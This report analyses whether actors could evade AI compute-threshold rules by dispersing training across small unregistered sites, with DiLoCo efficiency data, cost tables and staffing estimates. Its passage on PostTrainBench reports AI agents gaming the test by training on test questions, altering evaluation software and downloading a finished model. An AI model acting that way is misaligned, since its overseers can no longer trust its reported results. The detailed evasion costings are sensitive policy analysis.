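The 2023 experiments used models of 60 million to 400 million parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards. In the main experiment, the researchers trained a 150-million-parameter model conventionally for 24,000 steps, then continued on eight workers that exchanged updates every 500 steps. They measured perplexity, a measure of a model's uncertainty about the next token, so lower is better. DiLoCo reached 15.02. Data-parallel training reached 15.30 with the same time and computation, but required 500 times as much communication. A third run used the same computation on one worker, which made eight times as many updates in sequence. It reached 14.72 but took eight times as long.

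In the most careful study of how the loss depends on scale, Charles and colleagues tuned runs at seven model sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with one, two, four or eight replicas and H = 30. With eight replicas, the loss was 3.9 per cent higher than with data-parallel training for the smallest model and 1.1 per cent higher for the largest. With two replicas, it was slightly lower than with data-parallel training for the largest model and in later tests at 4 billion and 10 billion parameters.

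A single DiLoCo replica, which also uses an outer optimiser, beat ordinary training by at least as much as two replicas did at those sizes, so the improvement doesn't show that dispersing the chips helps. A developer with one site could use the same method, so the effect of dispersal is the difference between one DiLoCo replica and several. By that measure, four replicas were about 0.5 per cent worse than one at 10 billion parameters.

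Even a half per cent increase in loss matters, because loss falls slowly as developers spend more on training. In Charles and colleagues' fits for data-parallel training, doubling both the model's size and its training data takes four times the computation but lowers loss by only about 6 per cent. A 1 per cent increase in loss is therefore equivalent to wasting about a fifth of the computation.

Google DeepMind has since tested a version meant for its own data centres. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not require all replicas to finish a round together. Each replica trains at its own pace and sends fragments to a central synchroniser, which combines whatever has arrived. With eight replicas, the models performed about as well as conventionally trained ones at up to 9 billion parameters. The company's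 announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), reports an average benchmark score of 64.1 per cent, compared with 64.4 per cent for conventional training. Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

The main benefit was resilience. The researchers simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, so that some chip failed more than once a minute. Eight independent replicas still spent 88 per cent of the available time on useful training. A data-parallel system that could work around failed chips did so for 58 per cent of the time, and one that could not did so for 27 per cent. An evader could therefore lose a site to a power cut or an inspection without ending the run, provided the synchroniser survived.

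Covenant-72B is a much larger test but a less controlled one. On MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects, it scored 67.1 per cent, against 65.6 for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model trained conventionally on nearly twice as much text. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, it scored 80.6 against 84.3. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models also differed in their data and training recipes. Training data improved between 2023 and 2026, and better data could hide a considerable loss from distributing the training. The comparison shows that the method works at 72 billion parameters, but it doesn't measure how much computation the method wastes.

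All these experiments concern pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Later stages are easier to distribute. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones. Separate machines can generate these attempts using slightly outdated copies of the model. Epoch AI gives the example of INTELLECT-2, which improved an existing 32-billion-parameter model using attempts generated on more than 800 machines. An actor that already has a capable pretrained model, perhaps one published by someone else, can therefore skip pretraining, the stage that is hardest to distribute.

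### Four sources of loss

While a site trains alone, its weights don't reflect what the other sites have learned, so its update is partly out of date when it arrives, and more so the longer the gap between exchanges. In the 2023 experiments, exchanging updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by 2.9 per cent. Larger models tolerate long gaps better. Letting sites run at different speeds adds to the problem. When the Google synchroniser acted on the first update to arrive, a small model's average score on text tests fell from 54.4 to 51.4. Waiting briefly for slower sites raised it to 55.3.

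Compression makes each update less accurate. Covenant-72B's sites left out more than 98 per cent of the values each time. Discarding those values would have ruined the training, so the sites used error feedback: each site stored what it had not sent and added it, slightly reduced, to its next update. A change too small to send at first can build up until it is large enough. Douillard and colleagues found no loss of quality with Streaming DiLoCo's milder four-bit compression.

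The most serious loss comes from having many replicas. They learn from different text and may arrive at different solutions, and the average of two good solutions can be worse than either. Rahman compares this to two people walking down parallel valleys, where the midpoint between them may be on top of the hill. In the 2023 experiments, going from 16 replicas to 64 quadrupled the computation but did not improve the model, as perplexity went from 14.91 to 14.96. Epoch AI reads the results of Charles and colleagues as showing that eight replicas need about 1.5 times as much computation as one to produce an equally good model. If every further eightfold increase in replicas multiplies the computation needed by another 1.5, then 10,000 replicas would need about six times as much as one.

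A site's memory limits the size of the model it can train. In the simplest form of DiLoCo, each site must hold the whole model and the optimiser's records for every parameter. Douillard and colleagues calculate that DiLoCo needs two-thirds more memory than data-parallel training, although a site can keep most of the extra data in ordinary computer memory. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's treaty draft would leave unregistered, have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, which Rahman estimates is enough for a model with roughly 91 billion parameters.

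A 91-billion-parameter model is too small for a very large run. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations. Under a common rule called Chinchilla scaling, after a 2022 DeepMind model, a developer gets the lowest loss from a given amount of computation by using about 20 tokens per parameter. At 10^25 FLOP, that means a model with about 290 billion parameters trained on 5.8 trillion tokens. A 91-billion-parameter model would need 18 trillion tokens to use the same computation, or about 200 per parameter. The extra text still helps, but much less than a larger model would. Adding more sites doesn't solve this, because each new site has the same memory limit.

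Sites can get around the limit through pipeline parallelism, in which each site handles some of the model's layers. The sites then have to exchange intermediate results, called activations, during every step, and must compress those as well. Epoch AI points out that larger models suit this arrangement better. Doubling the width of the layers doubles the data passed between them but quadruples the computation within each one, so communication takes up a smaller share of the time.

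### Rahman's efficiency formula

Rahman combines these losses in two formulas. The starting point is C_throughput, the number of operations the chips actually carry out for training:

C_local = C_throughput × η

C_quality = C_local × χ

C_local is the amount of computation that would achieve the same on a single site with the same model size. C_quality is the amount that would produce an equally good model on a single site if the developer also chose the best model size. Both η (eta) and χ (chi) have a maximum of 1, which means no loss. The efficiency η is itself a product:

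η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

| Factor | What it measures | Values in Rahman's model |
|---|---|---|
| η_H | Loss from training alone for H steps | 1 − α log₁₀ H, where α falls as models grow; about 0.90 to 0.98 |
| η_comp | Loss from compressing updates | 0.99 at 150-fold compression |
| η_rep | Loss from averaging many replicas | 0.15 to 0.90; falls with more replicas, rises with model size |
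| η_act | Loss from compressing activations when sites share a model | 1 if every site holds a whole model; about 0.56 for eight-way sharing on cautious assumptions |
| χ | Loss from a model too small or too large for its data | 0.21 to 0.98 in the main scenarios |

For a model with 250 billion parameters, α is about 0.05. With H = 50, η_H is 1 − 0.05 × 1.7, or about 0.91.

At the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, Rahman's cheapest run has 34 replicas and an efficiency η of 0.37. Less than a tenth of the computation is lost to compression and to replicas training alone, so η_rep must be about 0.4, which means that using 34 replicas multiplies the computation needed by about 2.5. Epoch AI's rule of thumb gives a factor of 2 for 34 replicas, so Rahman is somewhat more pessimistic.

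The cost multiplier relative to the best single-site run is 1 / (η × χ). The next table shows it for Rahman's main scenarios, which all assume connections of 100 megabits per second and sites below the treaty's size limit.

| Target (C_local) | η | χ | Training data relative to the ideal for the model's size | Cost multiplier, 1/(ηχ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.3 times | 1.3 |
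| 10^25 FLOP | 0.37 | 0.63 | 7 times | 4.3 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (Llama 3.1-405B) | 0.15 | 0.32 | 26 times | 20 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 0.39 | 0.21 | 51 times | 12 |

The multiplier falls in the last row because the simulated developer changes method and has pairs of sites share each replica. At 10^25 FLOP, the chips perform about 2.7 × 10^25 operations to train a model that a well-designed single-site run could match with 6.4 × 10^24. At 10^26 FLOP, the equivalent single-site run would need only 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about the amount used to train GPT-4. A developer can therefore break a rule that counts operations and still end up with a weaker model than the legislators had in mind.

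Rahman considers χ too harsh when the excess training data is modest. Companies often train a small model for longer than the Chinchilla rule recommends because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. This justifies a factor of 1.3 and perhaps 7, but hardly 51. The multipliers also measure only computation. Hardware cost is separate, since developers can choose cheaper chips or train for longer.

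### How far the evidence reaches

Rahman fitted the main factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 replicas, then extrapolated them to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many replicas. The largest published DiLoCo-based run that Rahman cites, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP and combined updates from at most 20 sites at a time.

This matters more at higher thresholds. The scenario for 10^24 FLOP needs only two replicas of a 91-billion-parameter model, a modest step beyond what developers have already done. At 10^25 FLOP, the simulated run has about twice as many parameters and replicas as Covenant-72B and performs more than 50 times as many operations. That is a considerable stretch, but each part is plausible. At 10^26 FLOP, the run has more than 2,000 replicas, and no published experiment has tested η_rep near that number.

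A smaller extrapolation, over a fourfold increase in model size, has already gone wrong. Charles and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each number of replicas. These curves imply that four replicas should match data-parallel training at around 4 billion parameters and beat it at 10 billion, but in the 10-billion-parameter run, four replicas did 0.29 per cent worse than data-parallel training. The researchers had predicted the settings for that run instead of tuning them, which may explain the difference.

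Rahman generally tries to err on the side of underestimating the evader, and expects the methods to improve. After Covenant-72B appeared, Rahman raised the simulator's assumed compression from 16 times to 150. But some assumptions favour the evader, notably that there is enough text to train on without repetition. Rahman says the largest runs would need tens of trillions of tokens, but the formula for training computation gives roughly 235 trillion for a 180-billion-parameter model trained with about 2.5 × 10^26 operations. By comparison, DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion. Repeating text brings diminishing returns, so a dispersed run at 10^26 FLOP would probably produce an even weaker model than the table suggests. At 10^25 FLOP the requirement is about 28 trillion tokens, which is demanding but much less far-fetched.

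Two projects from the second half of 2026 address the main weaknesses. *Agora* (2026) describes training Pluralis-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, over the internet. The project split the model between workers, so that no machine had to hold all of it, and compressed everything the workers exchanged. *SPICE* (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, 2026) addresses the number of replicas. Each replica exchanges a small part of its weights with a few others, and contacts more of them as the total number of replicas grows. The paper reports that this limits the loss of quality seen in earlier peer-to-peer methods. If the method also works with hundreds of replicas and much larger models, Rahman's η_rep is too low, and the multipliers for the largest runs will come down.

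## How much more does a dispersed training run cost, and who can pay?

Keeping every site below the proposed registration limit raises the hardware cost of a small run by a little over half, and that of a very large run almost fortyfold. The cost estimates for dispersed hardware come from Rahman's simulation, which calculated the cheapest equipment that could reach each amount of training compute in about two years. Every site had to stay under the treaty draft's original limit of 16 H100-equivalents and use a 100-megabit internet connection.

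### The hardware bill

Rahman estimates hardware costs by roughly doubling the price of the chips to cover servers and networking. Calculating how much dispersal adds to the cost requires the price of the same run at a single site. The single-site estimates below apply Rahman's method to H100s, which gives about $50,000 per chip, including its share of the servers and networking. They assume that the chips run for two years at 40 per cent of their peak 8-bit speed, the rate implied by most of Rahman's totals. Each chip then performs about 5 × 10^22 operations, or about 10^18 per dollar of hardware.

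| Training total | Dispersed hardware (Rahman) | Single-site hardware (estimate) | Ratio of the two bills | 1/η | 1/(ηχ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | $1.6 million | $1 million | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 3.3 × 10^24 (DeepSeek-V3) | $6.3 million | $3.3 million | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 10^25 | $31 million | $10 million | 3.1 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | $91 million | $21 million | 4.3 | 3.9 | 11 |
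| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1-405B) | $441 million | $38 million | 12 | 6.6 | 20 |
| 10^26 | $3.8 billion | $100 million | 38 | 2.5 | 12 |

The last two columns convert efficiency into cost multipliers. At 10^25 FLOP, the multiplier 1/η is 1/0.37, or 2.7. Including the model-size penalty χ raises it to 1/(0.37 × 0.625), or 4.3. At 10^24 FLOP, the model is close to the ideal size, and both multipliers are about 1.3.

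Neither multiplier rises smoothly, because the simulator minimises hardware cost, not wasted operations. For Llama's total, it selects slower chips with a lot of memory for their speed, so that a site under the limit can hold more of them and train a larger model. These chips cost nearly twice as much per operation as H100s, so the bill rises twelvefold although 1/η is only 6.6. At 10^26 FLOP, pairs of sites share each copy of the model. This raises η, because there are fewer copies to average, but the chips spend most of their time waiting for data from the other site. Rahman's figures imply that they run at about 3 per cent of peak speed, compared with 40 per cent in the smaller runs. η does not count this idle time, but the developer still has to pay for the idle chips.

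Connection speed has a similar effect. Rahman estimates that hardware for 10^25 FLOP would cost $12.9 million at 1 gigabit per second, $119 million at 30 megabits and $2.8 billion at 10 megabits. The multiplier 1/(ηχ) for the $2.8 billion run is only 2.5, lower than for the $31 million run, because nearly all the money again goes to chips that sit waiting. The multiplier is therefore a useful guide to cost only while the chips stay busy.

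The estimates for the largest runs also depend on how much quality the developer loses by averaging many copies of the model. Epoch AI's rule of thumb gives a multiplier of about 3.5 for the several hundred sites in the Llama-sized run, roughly half of Rahman's 6.6. Rahman's totals could also be too low, because they are based on the treaty's original cluster definition. MIRI has since added a memory limit, which Rahman estimates would raise the cost of 10^25 FLOP by about 50 per cent. MIRI had earlier announced that the limit would nearly double the cost of frontier-scale runs.

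### When over-training pays for itself

An over-trained model, one trained on more text than is ideal for its size, is cheaper to run because it is smaller. Whether the savings cover the cost of the extra training depends on how much people use the model.

Rahman's 10^25 run produces a model with 160 billion parameters. By the Chinchilla rule, a single site could match its quality by training a model of about 230 billion parameters with 6.4 × 10^24 operations. The dispersed run performs 2.7 × 10^25 operations, about 2.1 × 10^25 more, but its smaller model needs about 30 per cent less computation for every token it processes.

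If running the larger model would have taken as much computation as training it, the smaller model would save users about 2 × 10^24 operations, a tenth of the extra training computation. If running it would have taken ten times as much, the saving would offset nearly all of the extra training. Rahman cites work suggesting that the computation used to run a model over its lifetime is generally within a factor of ten of the computation used to train it, so the true multiplier for a popular model is well below 4.3.

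A developer that has to keep the model secret is less likely to benefit. It cannot openly sell access to millions of customers, and a government that wants the model for a narrow purpose may not run it much. For these developers, the 4.3 figure is more accurate. At 10^26 FLOP, even a developer that spent ten times the training computation on running the model would recover only about half of the extra training computation.

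### Two years is a long time to train a model

Rahman derives the two-year limit from an Epoch AI model of the longest training run worth attempting. A developer that trains for too long will be overtaken by someone who starts later with better chips, better methods and more money. The maximum length in years is

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

where the three terms are the growth rates of hardware performance per dollar, software efficiency and spending. Each is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. At present, Rahman puts these factors at 1.37, 3 and 3.5, so the sum is 0.31 + 1.10 + 1.25, or about 2.67, and T is 4.5 months. Under the treaty, Rahman assumes factors of 1.06, 1.5 and 1.03. The sum falls to 0.49, and the limit becomes 740 days.

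The two-year figure therefore applies where a treaty has already slowed AI development. Rahman uses the same totals for evading the European and Californian laws, although development has not slowed under those laws. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in 4.5 months requires about 5.4 times the computing speed of the two-year run. At that speed, a two-year run would reach 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which falls between Rahman's $441 million run and a $2.3 billion run that reaches the estimated total for OpenAI's GPT-5. So a developer keeping to the treaty's site limit and trying to stay competitive would pay at least $441 million to cross the European threshold, not $31 million. In practice, a European developer has no cluster register to avoid and could use larger, cheaper sites.

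Finishing quickly also helps keep a run secret, since every month brings more chances of discovery. Rahman acknowledges this but claims that the simulated runs would still exceed the thresholds "by wide margins" in six months. The cost table contradicts that claim. Even running nonstop at peak speed, the $1.6 million setup would perform only about 10^24 operations in that time. At the speed Rahman assumes, and after the losses from dispersal, it would reach the equivalent of about 3 × 10^23, less than a third of the treaty's ban threshold.

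More hardware could still finish the run in six months. Interpolating between Rahman's totals gives a price of about $8 million for 10^24 FLOP, five times the two-year price. A 10^25 FLOP run would cost somewhat more than $441 million. Costs rise faster than speed because adding sites adds copies of the model, and averaging more copies wastes more of the computation.

A patient evader, however, may hardly need distributed training to break the treaty's ban. One unregistered site with about $800,000 of hardware can reach 10^24 FLOP in two years at half its peak speed, or about four-fifths of that total at 40 per cent. Around that threshold, adding a second site mostly shortens the run. Dispersal matters more at 10^25 FLOP, which would take the single site about twenty years.

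### Power, wages and repairs

Rahman's totals cover the purchase of hardware and leave out electricity, premises, wages and data.

Electricity is a small part of the cost. If each chip drew 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, and power cost 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, two years of electricity would cost about $2,500 per chip, or 5 per cent of the $50,000 for the chip and its equipment. The cost of premises is harder to estimate, because an actor might already own suitable buildings or might have to rent and rewire dozens.

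Wages matter most for the cheapest runs. Five specialists paid $200,000 a year would cost $2 million over two years, more than the hardware for a 10^24 FLOP run. The same team would add about 6 per cent to the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run, though a run with more sites would also need more technicians.

Some of the hardware will also fail during the run. Rahman cites Meta's training of Llama 3.1-405B, in which 16,384 H100s had 419 hardware failures in 54 days, or one for every 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a two-year run would have about one failure for every three chips. Many faults do not destroy a chip, but somebody has to diagnose them, and for each repair at a dispersed site, either someone must visit or part of the site sits idle for a time.

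Some training text is free, and a state or large firm may already hold a suitable collection. Money can't fully solve the shortage of text for the largest runs, since the simulated 10^26 run needs far more text than any developer is known to have collected.

Servers containing GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI) have also risen in price by at least 20 to 30 per cent, according to a *Financial Times* investigation described in TechRadar's *AI server giants including HPE, Dell and more are reportedly hiking prices*. Suppliers blame a memory shortage, and some have demanded more money months after signing a contract. Adding that increase to Rahman's prices would put the hardware for 10^25 at $37 million to $40 million. Nvidia has also told large customers to expect increases of more than 15 per cent on systems shipping from early 2027.

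### Buying or renting an ordinary cluster

A developer that doesn't need to hide its training run could rent the chips. H100s cost $2.95 an hour to rent in late November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At 40 per cent of its peak 8-bit speed, a chip performs 2.85 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so a dollar of rent buys about 10^18 FLOP. At that rate, a training run would cost about $1 million for 10^24 FLOP, $10 million for 10^25 and $100 million for 10^26.

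In mid-October, completed H100 rentals from specialist AI cloud companies averaged $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). One of these companies, Nebius, raised its list price to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. At these prices, renting enough H100s for 10^25 FLOP would cost between about $10 million and $16 million.

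The rental price of a chip is close to the cost of buying one and discarding it after two years, but a renter can finish sooner for the same money. Training with 10^25 FLOP takes about 3.5 million chip-hours, which a developer could get by renting 1,600 chips for three months. To train as quickly on its own chips, the developer would have to buy all 1,600 for about $80 million and find another use for them afterwards. A secret operator of unregistered sites also has to buy its chips and find later uses for them, and it bears the added losses from dispersing the training run.

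An owner can recover some of the money by selling the chips or reusing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found that rental prices for all the GPU models it tracked were 9 to 143 per cent higher than they would have been if chips lost value evenly over six years. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported that H100 rents had risen by 35 per cent since January. If resale prices fell evenly over six years, the owner could recover two-thirds of the purchase price after two years, so the net cost of the $31 million run would be about $10 million. A treaty that tracked every chip would make resale difficult, because the seller would have to explain where the chips had been.

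These are open-market prices. Export controls have pushed prices in China much higher. A rack of Nvidia's B300 chips that costs about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. The price of a complete server with H200s, an upgraded version of the H100, rose from about 2.1 million yuan in late 2025 to 5.75 million in September 2026, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H200 Spot "Cleared by the Hour"* (2026).

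Even buyers willing to pay such prices sometimes failed to buy any machines. About 60 per cent of the recorded enquiries were for fewer than ten machines, while most sellers wanted to sell at least 32 at a time. Shanghai Metals Market's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* gives a single purchase quote for H100 servers of 3.4 million yuan and a top monthly rent of 85,000 yuan. Two years at that rent would cost 2.04 million yuan, 40 per cent less than buying, although one quote is weak evidence of the market price.

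### Which actors have the money

The next table compares each actor class's budget with these prices. RAND's budgets are for one break-in, so the entries for states assume a government would spend no more on secret training than on one cyber operation. The $100 million for a startup or wealthy individual is only an illustration.

For a large firm, the table uses the $40 billion that Elon Musk says SpaceX has borrowed for chips and construction as it expands its AI data centres. His figure appears in the Asianet Newsable report on rising rents. The dispersed runs last two years, and their costs exclude wages and power. Two of the estimates are interpolations between Rahman's totals.

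| Actor class | Money assumed | Largest dispersed run its money covers | The same money spent on renting one cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals (OC1 and OC2) | $1,000 to $10,000 | None | 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP |
| Organised groups (OC3) | $1 million | None; the smallest costs $1.6 million | About 10^24 |
| Startups and wealthy individuals | $100 million, as an illustration | GPT-4's total, 2.1 × 10^25 | About 10^26 |
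| Open training collectives | Little cash; members lend chips | Depends on membership, not budget | Not applicable |
| Large AI firms | $40 billion, using SpaceX's loan | At least 10^26 | Not realistic; firms of this size build their own clusters |
| Ordinary state programmes (OC4) | $10 million | About 5 × 10^24 (interpolated) | About 10^25 |
| Top-priority state programmes (OC5) | $1 billion | About 5 × 10^25 (interpolated) | About 10^27 |

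Individuals cannot afford a dispersed run. Even $10,000 is less than a hundredth of the price of the smallest one. An organised group with $1 million could afford one unregistered site and fall slightly short of 10^24 operations in two years, but it would have almost nothing left for staff. The same money could rent that much computation in a few weeks if the group found a cloud company that did not check its customers.

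A startup with $100 million could buy the hardware for a 10^25 FLOP run and keep more than two-thirds of its money. The hardware for a 10^26 FLOP run would cost $3.8 billion. A large firm could afford either, and the larger sum is less than a tenth of SpaceX's loan. But the firm would be spending $3.8 billion on a run that would cost about $100 million at one site. Rahman calls the extra costs "economically unpalatable" at present, which seems fair as long as the firm has a legal way to train.

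An ordinary state programme could easily afford a run above the treaty's ban threshold, but would need to triple its $10 million budget to reach 10^25 FLOP. If it had to pay the reported Chinese markup on B300s, its $10 million would buy as much hardware as about $2.1 million elsewhere, enough for only the smallest run. With RAND's $1 billion budget, a top-priority programme could afford a run matching Llama's total compute, but not one of 10^26 FLOP. A government can set any budget it likes for a project it considers vital, so the $3.8 billion needed for the larger run is an obstacle mainly to states that are poor or unable to buy chips.

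Collectives don't fit the table because their members supply their own hardware. Epoch AI uses Folding@home, a project in which volunteers simulated proteins on their computers, to estimate how much computing power collectives could assemble. At its peak, the network performed 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second, enough for about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. After the sixfold loss that Epoch AI's rule of thumb gives for 10,000 machines, a training run of that size would match a single-site run of about 3.5 × 10^24 operations.

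Paying contributors could attract more hardware than goodwill does. Epoch AI estimates that Bitcoin miners, who earn money by running the network, have installed about $30 billion of equipment. A collective that offered its members a similar return might raise far more than any startup in the table, but no AI project has come near that scale.

### What the computation buys in 2026

A training run of 10^25 operations is now small for the largest companies. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated the effective training speed of a frontier data centre at about 3 × 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, 10^25 operations would take about nine hours and 10^26 just under four days. According to the same analysis, frontier runs had recently been growing fivefold each year, and a single gigawatt-scale site could support a run of 3 × 10^27 operations.

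Better methods have the opposite effect, because they let a given amount of computation produce a better model. Rahman uses a threefold improvement each year, a rate that Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024. GPT-4 was released about three and a half years ago, so at that rate a developer could now match it with about 4.5 × 10^23 operations, and the $1.6 million dispersed run would supply more than enough. If methods improved only twofold each year, matching GPT-4 would take about 1.9 × 10^24 operations, which the $6.3 million run could supply. The 2024 estimate predates much of the recent work on training models to reason, so a range is safer than a single rate.

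A developer with small sites may not be able to use all of these improvements. DeepSeek-V3 uses only a fraction of its 671 billion parameters for each token, which kept its training compute down to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. But all the parameters have to fit in memory. Rahman estimates that this would take more than seven times the memory of a site with 16 H100s, so sites of that size would have to share a copy between them. The $6.3 million run uses as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 but trains a much smaller model, so it would not reproduce DeepSeek-V3. Better training text and fine-tuning should still help a dispersed developer as much as any other.

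The $3.8 billion run costs about 120 times as much as the $31 million run but, after all the losses, yields only a little over three times the useful computation. With methods improving threefold each year, a developer could get the same gain by waiting about thirteen months.

A working treaty would change this comparison, because everyone else would have to stop at 10^24 operations. The secret run on $31 million of hardware, equivalent to 6.4 × 10^24 operations at a single site, would then involve more than six times as much useful computation as the best legal one. If methods still improved by 50 per cent a year, as Rahman assumes, legal models would close part of the gap during the two-year run, but the evader would still be about two and a half years ahead when it finished.

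## How many skilled people does it take, and can they keep it secret?

An actor that can pay for the hardware still needs a few specialists who can keep a model learning across many sites, and enough technicians to install the machines and replace failed parts. For some actors, skilled people seem to be scarcer than chips, so a shortage of engineers may stop them even if they have plenty of money. But the teams that have published distributed training runs are smaller than one might expect, and much of their software is free.

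### The engineers who keep the model learning

The startup Pluralis trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model over the internet in a public run called Node-0, which lasted more than three weeks and involved 303 participants and over 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs. Ordinary training software assumes reliable machines and fast links, so Pluralis's engineers had to write their own, which Snewin describes in detail in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*.

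Averaging the machines' updates often failed. When three machines share the averaging, each averages a third of the update. If one drops out halfway, the other two have averaged only two-thirds of it, and their copies of the model begin to differ. Some machines averaged with only a tenth of their peers. These failures were so common that the engineers let training continue instead of retrying, and averaged a small part of the weights directly every five steps to bring the copies back together. They also had to find a way for new machines to download the current weights without delaying the others, and a way to save a model whose parts had reached different steps.

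Some problems required knowledge of both networks and machine learning. The compression software recorded what each machine had left out of its updates, but the record became incorrect whenever averaging failed. In tests, an early version of the model recovered slowly from sudden jumps in its loss. The engineers fixed this by changing the model's architecture, but the change made the compression lose information, so they had to freeze some of the model's parameters to make the compression exact again.

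A secret operator could avoid much of this work. Pluralis accepted machines of different speeds from strangers, who could leave at any time or send false results. An operator that owns identical servers at every site has fewer dropouts and doesn't need to guard against false results from strangers. It can also use a central coordinator. In Rahman's main scenarios, the developer splits the model between sites, as Pluralis did, only for the two largest training totals. The operator would still have to get the compression right and notice when the model stopped learning.

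The citation for the Node-0 code lists eight people, and the 2023 DiLoCo paper has nine authors. Author lists are a rough guide to team size because they may omit support staff and include people who helped only briefly. Both lists also come from small projects that worked. Node-0 processed 36 billion tokens, using about 1.6 × 10^21 operations, or roughly 1/600 of the treaty draft's ban threshold. Covenant-72B used about half as many operations as the draft would allow, so it is better evidence that the methods work near that threshold. Five to ten good specialists seems a reasonable guess for a dispersed run of 10^24 or 10^25 operations, but nobody has published a dispersed run of 10^25.

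Pluralis's small team relied on HiveMind, an open-source library that already had tools for machines to find one another, exchange data despite dropouts and average their results. Snewin writes that Pluralis, with its limited resources, could not have built its own library without HiveMind. A later team can also start from the Node-0 code, which Pluralis has put on GitHub.

Routine supervision has also become easier. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes developers taking turns on call to restart failed runs by hand. Meta automated most of this work when it trained Llama 3.1-405B. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, but only three interruptions needed significant manual intervention.

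The remaining faults can be hard even for experts to diagnose. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports that 37 interruptions in a run on about 32,000 GPUs came from numerical errors, some of which corrupted results without stopping the machine. Engineers traced all 37 to seven machines, and each investigation took several hours to several days. In a dispersed run, one faulty machine could feed bad updates into the average that every site receives.

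### AI agents as substitute staff

An evader that cannot hire enough engineers might use AI agents, systems that write code and carry out long tasks on their own. PostTrainBench, a test that Clark describes in *ImportAI 449*, measures how well agents do part of this work. Each agent gets a small pretrained model, one H100 and ten hours to improve the model's score on a given benchmark. The agent has to find the data and build the training software itself.

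The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2 per cent. Without further training, the models scored 7.5 per cent, and versions trained by human teams scored 51.1 per cent. The humans worked in their own laboratories, presumably without the ten-hour limit, so the gap partly reflects their greater resources. The gap was also narrowing quickly, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 9.9 per cent about six months earlier. Developers have released stronger models since the test, so these scores probably understate what agents can do now.

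The agents also cheated. Some trained on the test questions, one altered the evaluation software to raise its score, and another downloaded a finished model instead of improving the one it had been given. The more capable agents were better at finding these shortcuts. An experienced engineer might notice that a score is implausibly high, but an evader that uses agents because it has no such engineers may not discover the cheating until it has spent months training a poor model.

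PostTrainBench suggests that agents can take over some of the programming for a small team if at least one or two people on it can check the results. It offers little evidence about pretraining across dozens of sites, which takes months and involves faulty hardware. Replacing programmers with agents leaves the overseer with fewer potential whistleblowers. Scher points out that AI systems are easy to copy and harder to detect than researchers, particularly if they are small enough to run on consumer hardware. But an evader who rents an agent from an AI company has to send its code and instructions to that company's servers.

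### The people who install and repair the machines

AI agents cannot replace a broken chip. Rahman argues that a dispersed operation needs a much larger workforce than a single data centre because people have to buy, install and maintain equipment at every site. Failure records from earlier runs can be used to estimate roughly how much larger.

Rahman's rate of one hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours is too high because it includes all of Meta's unexpected interruptions. Meta attributed only about 78 per cent of them, or roughly 327, to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. That is one hardware fault per 65,000 chip-hours, or a little over one for every four chips in two years.

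Other runs had quite different failure rates. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, reports one or two GPU failures a week on the 384 GPUs that trained BLOOM, and more than 40 interruptions in two weeks on the 992 GPUs that trained Meta's OPT. *TrainMover* (2024) cites another Meta figure, a mean of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 GPUs. The 2026 run on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers each day, which is one per 83,000 chip-hours if each server held eight GPUs.

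The next table applies these rates to two of Rahman's simulated runs. The run at 10^25 FLOP uses 544 chips at 34 sites, and the run at 10^26 uses about 75,000 chips at 4,706 sites.

| Record | Chip-hours per event | Time between events, 544 chips | Time between events, 75,000 chips | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000-GPU run, all interruptions | 83,000 | 6.4 days | 67 minutes | *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* |
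| Llama 3.1-405B, hardware only | 65,000 | 5 days | 52 minutes | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| Llama 3.1-405B, all unexpected interruptions | 51,000 | 3.9 days | 40 minutes | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
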